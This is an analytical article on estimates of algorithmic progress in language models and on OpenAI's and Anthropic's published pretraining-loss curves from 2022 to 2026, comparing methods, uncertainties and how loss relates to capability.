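Some kinds of text are already scarce. Lovelace and colleagues note that collections of mathematics, code and text in less common languages are often far smaller than laboratories have the compute to train on. Stronger weight decay and ensembles could help with these kinds of text much sooner.

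If compute keeps growing after general text runs out, data efficiency becomes the main way to improve pretraining, because larger models alone can reduce only part of the remaining loss. Doubling data efficiency would let compute grow fourfold before text became scarce again. Compute would grow that much in about ten months at 5× a year, or in two years at 2× a year. Villalobos and colleagues think that better data efficiency, generated text and other kinds of data will together probably overcome the shortage. However, they could not say how much of past algorithmic progress had reduced the text needed for training as well as the compute.

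## Estimates of algorithmic progress from published models

Controlled experiments measure one method or dataset at a time. To estimate total algorithmic progress, researchers usually compare models that laboratories built for other reasons. These models differ in size, data, methods and release date all at once, so researchers must make assumptions about how compute affects performance to estimate what better methods contributed.

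### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made an early estimate that needed few such assumptions. Their baseline was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Hernandez and Brown trained a series of later published designs, mostly with public code, and counted the FLOP each used to reach that accuracy.

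By 2019 the most efficient design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes over the photographs and used half as many FLOP per pass. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, a gain of 1.7× a year.

Even this direct measurement depends on training details. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes. If its designers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the newer models' learning-rate schedules, which often raised their measured efficiency two to four times.

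OpenAI, where both worked, published a summary with faster gains on other tasks. In translation, a transformer beat a network from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, an efficiency gain of about 3.9× a year. All these figures describe catch-up progress, which means reaching an existing capability with less compute. The method doesn't measure the work of creating a capability for the first time. OpenAI thought this generally involves more conceptual progress than later reducing the compute required.

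### A scaling law with a time term

Retraining old designs is very expensive for large language models. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) fitted a statistical model to published results instead of retraining. It estimated that the compute needed for image recognition halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25.4 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues then adapted this approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024).

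"Algorithmic progress in language models" collected data on more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and the team's own tests. The models dated from 2012 to 2023, and each had a perplexity score on at least one of three standard texts, two drawn from Wikipedia and the third the Penn Treebank. About 231 models had a known perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data. To stop a few papers from dominating, the team used at most three models from each, which removed about 50 of these.

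The team then added time to the Chinchilla formula:

L = A/(N·e^(nt))^α + B/(D·e^(dt))^β

Here t is the publication date in years, and n and d are the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more useful. A newer model can therefore reach the same loss with fewer parameters and tokens. The team left out the floor, E, because they could not estimate it from their data, and found that including it made little difference.

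Compute is proportional to N times D, so better methods multiply effective compute by e^(n+d) each year, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(n + d) years. The central fitted values are n = 0.06 and d = 0.90, which give a halving time of 8.7 months. Refitting the formula to resampled versions of the data gave a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The median corresponds to a gain in effective compute of about 2.7× a year, and the interval to gains of 1.8× to 6.3×.

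The split between these two rates is unreliable, though the estimates imply that nearly all the progress came from using data better. When the data were resampled, a higher estimate for one rate usually came with a lower estimate for the other, and only their combined effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. The fit also can't separate the effect of better training text from the effect of using the same text better.

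Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave a median of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Some versions let the exponents α and β change over time, as they would if new methods helped large models more. These predicted the data almost as well, so the published results could not show whether gains grow with scale.

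The 22,000-fold fall in required compute comes from extending a trend with a halving time of 7.5 months over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. A halving time of 8.4 months would give about 7,400-fold, and the ends of the 95% interval would give 190-fold and 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues note that their data contains no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it contributed more than algorithms did.

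In the preferred formula, the switch to transformers gives a nearly constant gain of about 7×, or a fifth of all algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues, who allowed the gain to grow with compute in their ablations, attributed 72% of the total progress they measured to the same switch.

Another weakness is that the formula assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, reports the researcher Parker Whitfill's objection that this could bias the estimate in either direction. For example, if laboratories with more compute also have better methods, the fit would count some of the gains from methods as gains from compute. Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" because true growth could be as much as nine times slower than his estimate.

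### Benchmark scores instead of loss

Perplexity misses most gains from post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, therefore uses the capability scores behind the ECI. On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The paper assumes that

C = k·ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the model's methods and data.

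The team first estimated k from families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. Only three families had enough data, and all were generations of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's score. With k fixed, the team could calculate b for every other model with known training compute. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same gain from compute alone would take about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)).

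The estimate depends heavily on which model family is used. Llama 2 gives 4× a year, Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the full range is 1× to 50×. The paper also holds k constant over time and scale, which rules out methods that make extra compute more valuable.

The best models improved by 0.55 units a year in total. If the central estimate is right, they would have improved by about 0.3 units a year with constant compute (the paper's range is 0.1 to 0.5), a little over half the actual rate.

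Benchmark scores may also rise because developers train models to do well on the tests. The team compared scores on benchmarks that laboratories publicise with scores on benchmarks they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the publicised ones, equal to about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Catch-up progress since 2023

Ho's essay also lists a much higher estimate, made in December 2025 by Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, he found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models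 gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score.

Scher's median estimate of algorithmic progress across the score levels was 16× a year, and his weighted average was 57×, which he rounded to 60×. The slopes for individual levels ranged from 2× to about 30,000×. His overall judgement was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Two Chinese models show how such a large gain can arise. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier, with about 11 times less training compute. That is a rate of about 46× a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it produced roughly seven times as many tokens on the same tests, so some of the saving in training compute came from using more inference compute.

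A critic objected that a few inefficient large models drove the result. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 probably used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. When such a model is the first to reach a score, progress looks very fast once a more efficient model matches it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, reached the same score level as Grok 3 about a week later, with far less estimated compute.

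Scher replied by repeating the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×. Several score levels that had never included either model also showed gains of 16× to 26× a year. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still thought the figures were too high because newer models are better tuned to benchmarks and more likely to use long reasoning. Both agreed that catch-up progress was much faster than 3× a year. Scher predicted that matching a particular DeepSeek model a year later would take 20 times less compute, and the critic predicted about 13 times less.

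The reply deals with those two models, but the method is still fragile. It always selects the model with the lowest compute estimate, so an estimate that is too low can determine the trend.

### Amodei's compute multipliers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, can see improvements that his company doesn't publish. In January 2025 he guessed that algorithmic progress was about 4× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes him as saying that every leading company regularly finds compute multipliers, which are often small (about 1.2×), sometimes medium (about 2×), and very occasionally large (about 10×).

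If these gains multiply, two medium improvements or about eight small ones would give 4× in a year. A single large one would equal 20 months of progress at that rate. Progress could therefore be uneven even if the long-run average were steady. Amodei gave no data or uncertainty interval, and his figure includes gains from running models more efficiently on hardware, which FLOP-based estimates exclude.

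### Why the estimates differ

The table converts halving times into yearly rates. Intervals are 95% unless marked otherwise.

| Estimate | Quantity measured | Period | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute to match AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | None |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Training compute for a given image-recognition performance | From 2012 | 2.5× | 1.4–10× |
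| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining compute for a given perplexity | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given capability score, based on the best models | Up to 2025 | 6× | 1–50× across model families |
| Scher | Lowest training compute that reaches a given benchmark score | 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× (80%, around a guess of 20×) |
| Amodei | Improvements in methods and hardware use | January 2025 | 4× | None |

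Scher's figure is the highest partly because catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. Followers know that a capability is possible, can often read how others achieved it, and can train on the outputs of stronger models. Measuring progress at the frontier requires knowing how much compute it would take to build today's best model with the methods of a few years ago. Nobody has tried this, so researchers can only estimate the answer by extrapolating from smaller models.

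Distillation can make methods appear to have improved much more than they have. In an example from Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of BERT, an older language model, with 3% of the training compute, an apparent 33-fold improvement in methods. The *Rosetta Stone* paper excluded models known to be distilled, but laboratories often don't disclose distillation. Including the known cases changed the paper's central estimate only from 6× to 5×, so distillation probably doesn't explain most of the estimated improvement.

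Training and inference efficiency can also improve at different rates. In image recognition the rates were similar, and the inference compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 15 months. A language model that reasons at length may need less training compute but more compute for every answer, so reducing training compute doesn't necessarily reduce the total compute needed for its results.

The estimates also cover different stages of training. Ho and colleagues measured only pretraining, while the benchmark-based estimates include some gains from post-training without fully counting its compute. Ho's best guess for all training is now 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He finds the implications hard to believe, since at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier and whose design is not very different.

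### Byrnes's critique

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, that both the eight-month halving time and Amodei's estimate of 4× a year are misleading. He divides past improvements into several kinds and asks how much each has contributed and whether it can continue.

He thinks the switch to transformers and the correction to the balance of model size and data were both very important improvements to the core learning algorithm. He estimates that other changes to the algorithm have given a total gain of less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. That includes 2× to 3× from mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5× from several smaller changes, and perhaps 2× from tricks that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test.

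Engineers also tune software to particular chips. Byrnes thinks this can make a crude early version 20 times as fast, but it can't produce endless exponential growth, because a chip can't run above 100% of its peak speed and a number can't take up less than one bit. He considers better data important but can't say how much it has contributed. RL, the ability to process images, and changes that let models handle long passages are also hard to express as multipliers.

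Byrnes argues, based on Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, that Ho and colleagues' trend mostly reflects the growing advantage of two old discoveries as models became larger.

Byrnes objects that Amodei may be double counting. A gain of 4× a year for seven years would come to about 16,000×, and even if progress was slower at first, Byrnes thinks Amodei's claim implies at least 3,000×. He can't find enough algorithmic improvements to explain that, and he suspects that some of the claimed gain belongs under hardware. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that the larger network cuts utilisation from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore utilisation to 60%, the company could call this a 1.5× algorithmic gain. But if it also counts the full increase in chips as compute growth, it counts the same improvement twice.

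As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold fall could consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from the core algorithm, 2.5× from hardware-specific tuning and 8× from better data. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

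Byrnes says he wrote the post quickly and has no experience training language models. His limit of 10× also looks low compared with the gain of more than 30× in the nanoGPT speedrun, though some of the tricks used there may not work in large models. Byrnes and others outside the laboratories cannot check Amodei's multipliers.

The disagreement matters less for forecasts than one might expect from the range of rates. Suppose compute growth falls from 5× to 2× a year while algorithmic progress continues unchanged. At Byrnes's rate of 1.3× a year for the core algorithm, annual growth in the logarithm of effective compute would fall to 51% of its earlier rate. It would fall to 65% if algorithmic progress were 2.7× a year, and to 73% if it were 6×.

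### Separating compute from algorithms

Over the past decade, newer models have generally had both more compute and better methods. A simple example shows why this makes their effects hard to separate. Suppose the best model's compute grows tenfold every year and its score rises by 10 points every year. Here are two explanations:

| Explanation | Score in 2024 | Score in 2025 | 2026, if compute grows tenfold | 2026, if compute only doubles |
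|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold compute adds 10 points, better methods add none | 30 | 40 | 50 | 43 |
| Tenfold compute adds 4 points, better methods add 6 a year | 30 | 40 | 50 | 47 |

Both explanations fit the past perfectly. The first implies that there has been no algorithmic progress, while the second implies that a year of better methods is worth as much as 32 times the compute. Because compute and time rise in step, regression can't distinguish the two explanations from each other or from any mixture of them, even with more models on the same trend.

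Real models don't all lie on one trend, so a regression can produce an estimate, but the estimate depends on the models that deviate from the trend. A small model released in 2025 could show what newer methods achieve with less compute, unless it was trained on a larger model's outputs. A model trained with unusually high compute could help isolate the effect of compute, but not if its developer had weaker methods.

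The *Rosetta Stone* paper's estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely with how it estimates the benefit of compute. Using all models together, without allowing for release dates, gives 2.7× to 3.5× a year, but this credits compute with some of the gains from better methods. Fitting compute and release date together gives 20×. The paper's main estimate of 6× avoids crediting those gains to compute by comparing models that share a recipe, but it is based on only 12 Llama models.

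A real slowdown in compute growth would break the correlation between compute and time. If scores kept rising almost as fast, better methods must have produced much of the gain. If progress slowed sharply, either compute had mattered more or the methods had depended on growing compute for their gains. Distinguishing these would require training models with old and new methods at several scales.

Ho writes that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is probably the reason. This may be evidence of progress in pretraining, but compute figures for the leading models are uncertain, and laboratories could have shifted compute to RL or let models reason for longer. A cleaner test would compare, on the same test text, base models that one laboratory trained with similar compute in different years.

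## Pretraining losses and released models, 2022 to 2026

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic came close to publishing such a comparison when each released the pretraining losses of its models over several years. The figures are relevant to a dispute that began two years earlier, after news reports suggested that larger training runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains.

### The disappointing runs of 2024

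By the end of 2024, the leading laboratories had gone many months without releasing a much larger model. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, an article from that December, collects press reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were disappointed with recent large training runs. Bloomberg reported that an upcoming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model of its generation. The Information reported that Orion, which OpenAI had intended as the successor to GPT-4, was better than earlier models, but that the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

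In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company that year, told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end. He argued that computing power was growing but the supply of text was not, because there is only one internet. Villalobos and colleagues forecast a shortage of text around 2028, so the shortage doesn't explain why training runs in 2024 would disappoint.

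The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by Understanding AI, disputed the press reports. It said that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus and that the model had improved with scale as expected. By its account, Anthropic kept the model in-house to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's answers during training. A company might do this because large models cost more to run, a difference reflected in Anthropic's prices of $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A laboratory has little reason to sell a large model if it can transfer most of that model's ability to a smaller one.

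Smaller models were improving quickly. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 3 Opus, its previous best model, on several benchmarks, and Google made a similar claim for Gemini 2.0 Flash over the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The lack of large releases was therefore weak evidence that large runs had failed.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Two months later it released o3, a model trained with RL to reason at length before answering, which scored higher than GPT-4.5 on most hard benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that August, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier generation had used more than the one before. OpenAI hasn't published compute figures for either model.

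One explanation is that returns to pretraining had fallen, so another large run would have cost a great deal and improved the model little. The other is that chips were short and RL could improve models with fewer of them. Laboratories had only just begun to use RL at scale and still used little compute for it, so a tenfold increase would take far fewer chips than a tenfold increase over the largest pretraining run.

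Either explanation would have led OpenAI to the same decision in 2025, but they have different implications for the future of pretraining. If returns to pretraining had fallen permanently, more chips wouldn't revive it. If RL was only a cheaper way to improve models, laboratories would go back to larger or better pretraining runs once they had more chips or RL became expensive too.

### OpenAI's loss figures

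On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. His essay gives approximate figures for a few models. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 gives more precise figures for other models in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article about Anthropic's reply.

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
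| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| First models with new skills in cybersecurity and mathematics | 2026 | below 0.8 |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 2026 | about 0.76 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | none by early December 2026 | 0.732 |

The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code that the company keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies most on the score on this text to judge its pretraining. The older models' scores come from the same text, so a change of test can't explain the curve.

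Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's base models hardly improved for almost three years. thezvi points out that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-4, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning. The loss started falling again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the released models' losses. The loss fell 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR puts the speed-up at roughly 4 to 10 times.

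The first line averages periods in which loss fell at very different rates. GPT-4's loss was about 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, and OpenAI released the two models within about a year of each other. Loss then almost stopped falling. The pace in 2026 is about twice that of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and the factor of seven partly reflects the long slow period between them.

OpenAI attributes most of the 2026 fall to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI systems automating the work. But Pachocki writes that AI had already made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. He doesn't say how much of the credit belongs to research and how much to compute, which matters most for predicting what happens if compute grows more slowly.

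Pachocki published the figures to argue that developers should agree on loss limits and stay within them until they can better understand and monitor their models. PYMNTS notes that he did not set an initial limit or a date.

### Is the shape of the curve real?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about the economics of AI scaling, worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi, who reports Ord's concern, thinks this is unlikely but possible.

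OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected the losses for this. If the newer tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be about 0.96 per new token, and the drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would be about 0.05 instead of less than 0.01. The standstill would then have begun in 2024 rather than 2023. The tokenizer change can't explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI switched tokenizers again, and Microsoft's statement that it uses the same tokenizer doesn't suggest another switch.

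The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it could overrepresent a few projects or programming styles that newer models happen to predict well. Random error is probably not the main problem, because every model is tested on the same passages. An unusually hard file raises all the scores together, so its effect largely cancels out when models are compared.

Test code could also have leaked into the training data through copies or close variants. If a model had memorised a tenth of the test tokens and predicted them almost perfectly, its average loss would fall from 0.90 to about 0.81 even if it predicted the rest no better.

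Microsoft's result makes this less likely. Its new base model, which Mustafa Suleyman calls MAI-2 Base, scored 0.819 on the same test, and he said it was in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So a different company with its own training data also got well below the losses of 2023 to 2025. Microsoft works closely with OpenAI and had access to the test set, so the check isn't fully independent, but leaks of OpenAI's code into OpenAI's own training data can't explain Microsoft's score.

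The choice of code is a bigger concern. OpenAI warns that performance on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the text it trained them on. Recent models could have the opposite problem. If OpenAI put much more code into its training data in 2026, the loss on code would fall faster than the loss on ordinary prose. Newer models' training data also includes newer software libraries, and these models may predict AI-assisted code more easily. OpenAI hasn't published a matching series on general text, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall is specific to code.

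### The effect of the unknown floor

The Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of how much estimates of effective compute gains in OpenAI's series depend on the unknown loss floor. If reducible loss, the part above the floor, shrinks as C^−0.15, the gain in effective compute between two models is the ratio of the earlier model's reducible loss to the later model's, raised to the power 1/0.15. The table applies this to two of the loss drops in OpenAI's series, using several possible floors.

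| Assumed floor | GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2× | 3× |
| 0.5 | 1.6× | 18× |
| 0.6 | 1.9× | 69× |
| 0.7 | 2.7× | about 3,100× |

The total fall in loss since GPT-4o represents a gain in effective compute of between threefold and several thousandfold, depending on the floor. The exponent adds uncertainty because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to general text rather than code.

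The figures for GPT-4.5 vary much less. The floor must be below 0.732, because OpenAI has a model with that loss, so GPT-4.5 gained at most about 3.3× in effective compute over GPT-4o. If GPT-4.5 used around ten times as much compute as its predecessors, as outsiders widely assumed, it gained much less than the formula predicts. This supports the press reports of 2024, at least for that run. It doesn't show whether the shortfall came from a flaw in the run, a shortage of good data, or a weaker effect of scale on code.

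The acceleration in 2026 can't be an artifact of not knowing the loss floor. The same drop in loss removes a larger share of the reducible loss when it starts from a lower level. With a floor of 0.6, for example, a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 removes a sixth of the reducible loss, while a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 removes a quarter. Measured as a share of reducible loss, the speed-up is therefore larger than METR's factor of seven, whatever the floor is.

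### Anthropic's loss figures

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and argued that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI development. 机器之心 gives these figures from his charts, with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

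| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Late 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Late summer 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
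| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI use different test texts and tokenizers, so only the changes within each series are informative.

Anthropic's loss curve has steepened, but less than 机器之心's description of a sharp downward turn in 2026 suggests. The loss fell about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.025 a year from there to Mythos Preview, and 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. The last rate is 2.4 times the first.

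Even that figure overstates the rate, because it runs from one model's release date to another's completion date, and companies usually finish a model some time before they release it. If the November model came out in February 2027, the rate would be 0.030 a year. Among released models alone, from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, it was between 0.02 and 0.03.

Anthropic's earlier progress was also uneven. The loss fell 0.016 in the four months between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at least as fast as in 2026, even though Opus was the largest model in its family and Sonnet was mid-sized. Anthropic was therefore improving its pretraining in 2024, before the reports of disappointment. The loss then stayed flat for at least eight months, so a few quick drops in 2026 don't establish a new long-run rate.

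### Loss compared with capability

The three Claude Sonnet models have nearly the same loss, but their AECI scores rise from 130 to 140.5. They may well share a base model or have very similar ones. Either way, the gain must have come almost entirely from post-training and letting the models reason for longer, since neither affects pretraining loss.

OpenAI's models show a larger gain of the same kind. Kaplan's comparison, as 机器之心 reports it, includes these scores:

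| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5 has a lower pretraining loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. RL and longer reasoning put o1 15.5 points and o3 22 points above GPT-4o, with almost no change in loss.

GPT-4o is a fairer comparison for judging GPT-4.5's pretraining, since neither model was trained to reason at length. GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher and had a better base model, though some of the gain probably came from post-training, which had also improved in the nine months between the two releases. These scores suggest that pretraining was still making models more capable in early 2025, but that RL was doing so faster and probably with fewer chips. This favours the view that RL needed less compute for a given gain, although GPT-4.5's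 small fall in loss suggests that returns from that particular run were also poor.

From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the AECI rose 3.6 points for every 0.01 fall in loss. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell 0.141 and the AECI rose 27.4 points, or 1.9 points for every 0.01. A given fall in loss came with about half as large a gain in 2026, even counting everything RL added in the meantime as a pretraining gain. Kaplan's team ran the OpenAI models with public settings and Claude with its best internal ones, so the AECI may understate what GPT-6.2 Astra can do.

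The top score on the public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) didn't start rising faster in 2026, even though OpenAI's loss fell seven times as fast that year as before. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. METR also noted that capability hadn't sped up to match the loss, and took this as a sign that a given drop in loss doesn't consistently produce the same gain in capability.

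There are at least three possible reasons. Gains from RL may have slowed just as gains from pretraining increased, leaving the total unchanged. Better prediction of OpenAI's code may not have carried over fully to the broad range of tasks in the index. Or benchmarks may be poor at detecting what the newest base models add. This is close to the view of Pachocki, who warns that upcoming models may gain skills that nobody tests for today.

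His main example of a sudden gain in ability is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and began to get groundbreaking results after it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. But as thezvi objects, this doesn't show that the lower loss caused the jump. Everything else about OpenAI's models was improving too, and the upgraded model probably had newer post-training. A better test would apply the same post-training to two base models with different losses.

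Pachocki expects more new capabilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. If OpenAI's loss kept falling from 0.732 in November 2026 at METR's rate of 0.156 a year, it would reach that range in early 2027. His forecast is testable, although he doesn't say which capabilities he expects.

Among Anthropic's 2026 models, lower loss usually goes with a higher AECI score, but the relationship is loose. Fable 5 and the unreleased November model differ by 0.025 in loss and 16.4 points in score, while Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower. The unreleased August model scored lower than Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss.

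The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that ECI progress sped up only once at each company, by a factor of about two. OpenAI's speed-up came in 2024 with its first reasoning models, and Anthropic's came in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both came from large-scale RL, whereas METR links Anthropic's to AI's help with research.

OpenAI's losses fit the RL explanation well, because they hardly changed in 2024, when its models were improving fastest. Anthropic's case is less clear because its loss fell from 0.279 to 0.250 between February 2025 and April 2026. Better pretraining therefore probably contributed to its acceleration, along with whatever RL added.

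### Lower loss and wrong answers

A model with a lower loss can give less accurate answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on confidence.

For example, suppose two models answer ten two-option questions. Model A gives the right option a probability of 0.6 every time, so it gets all ten right, with an average loss of 0.51. Model B gives the right option a probability of 0.95 on eight questions and 0.3 on the other two. It gets only eight right, but its average loss is lower, at 0.28, because it is much more confident when it is right.

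This is unlikely to explain a fall as large as OpenAI's, but it makes small differences between models hard to interpret. Kaplan also describes training choices that can change a model's measured loss while leaving the finished product about as good. According to 机器之心, these choices include how quickly the learning rate falls at the end of training, extra training objectives, and whether the format of the test text matches the training data.

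### Frontier models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder and co-author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, wrote that outsiders tend to overestimate how much training compute the company uses. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took far less. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that these include models that advanced the frontier, and that McCandlish credits better algorithms with much of the recent progress.

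Grok 4 used about five times that limit, and a run on Epoch AI's trend in November 2026 would have used about 40 times the limit. Anthropic therefore built some of the best models of 2026 with much smaller runs than the trend implies. Kaplan thinks a company could even stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, as AI makes research more productive.

Microsoft's new base model makes the claim more plausible. Exame reported that Microsoft trained it on 16,000 chips for 38 days. If the chips were Nvidia GB200s, which each peak at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and ran at 40% of that speed, the run used roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With lower-precision arithmetic, which is about twice as fast, it could have used 10²⁶. So Microsoft reached a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test, well below GPT-4.5's 0.876, with a run close to or below Anthropic's limit.

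McCandlish's statement doesn't show that Anthropic's training compute has stopped growing. According to a writer quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that the company expected future models to be much bigger. Both statements give only an upper limit on compute. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a model from late 2026 used 9 × 10²⁵, both would be true and compute would still have grown about 2.4× a year.

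The word "most" is also consistent with a few larger runs. If Anthropic trained one very large model and used its outputs to teach the others, as SemiAnalysis described for Claude 3.5 Opus, the smaller models' own training compute would understate the compute used to create them. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all need it. The evidence therefore suggests that single runs don't need to keep getting larger, but it doesn't show that less compute is needed overall.

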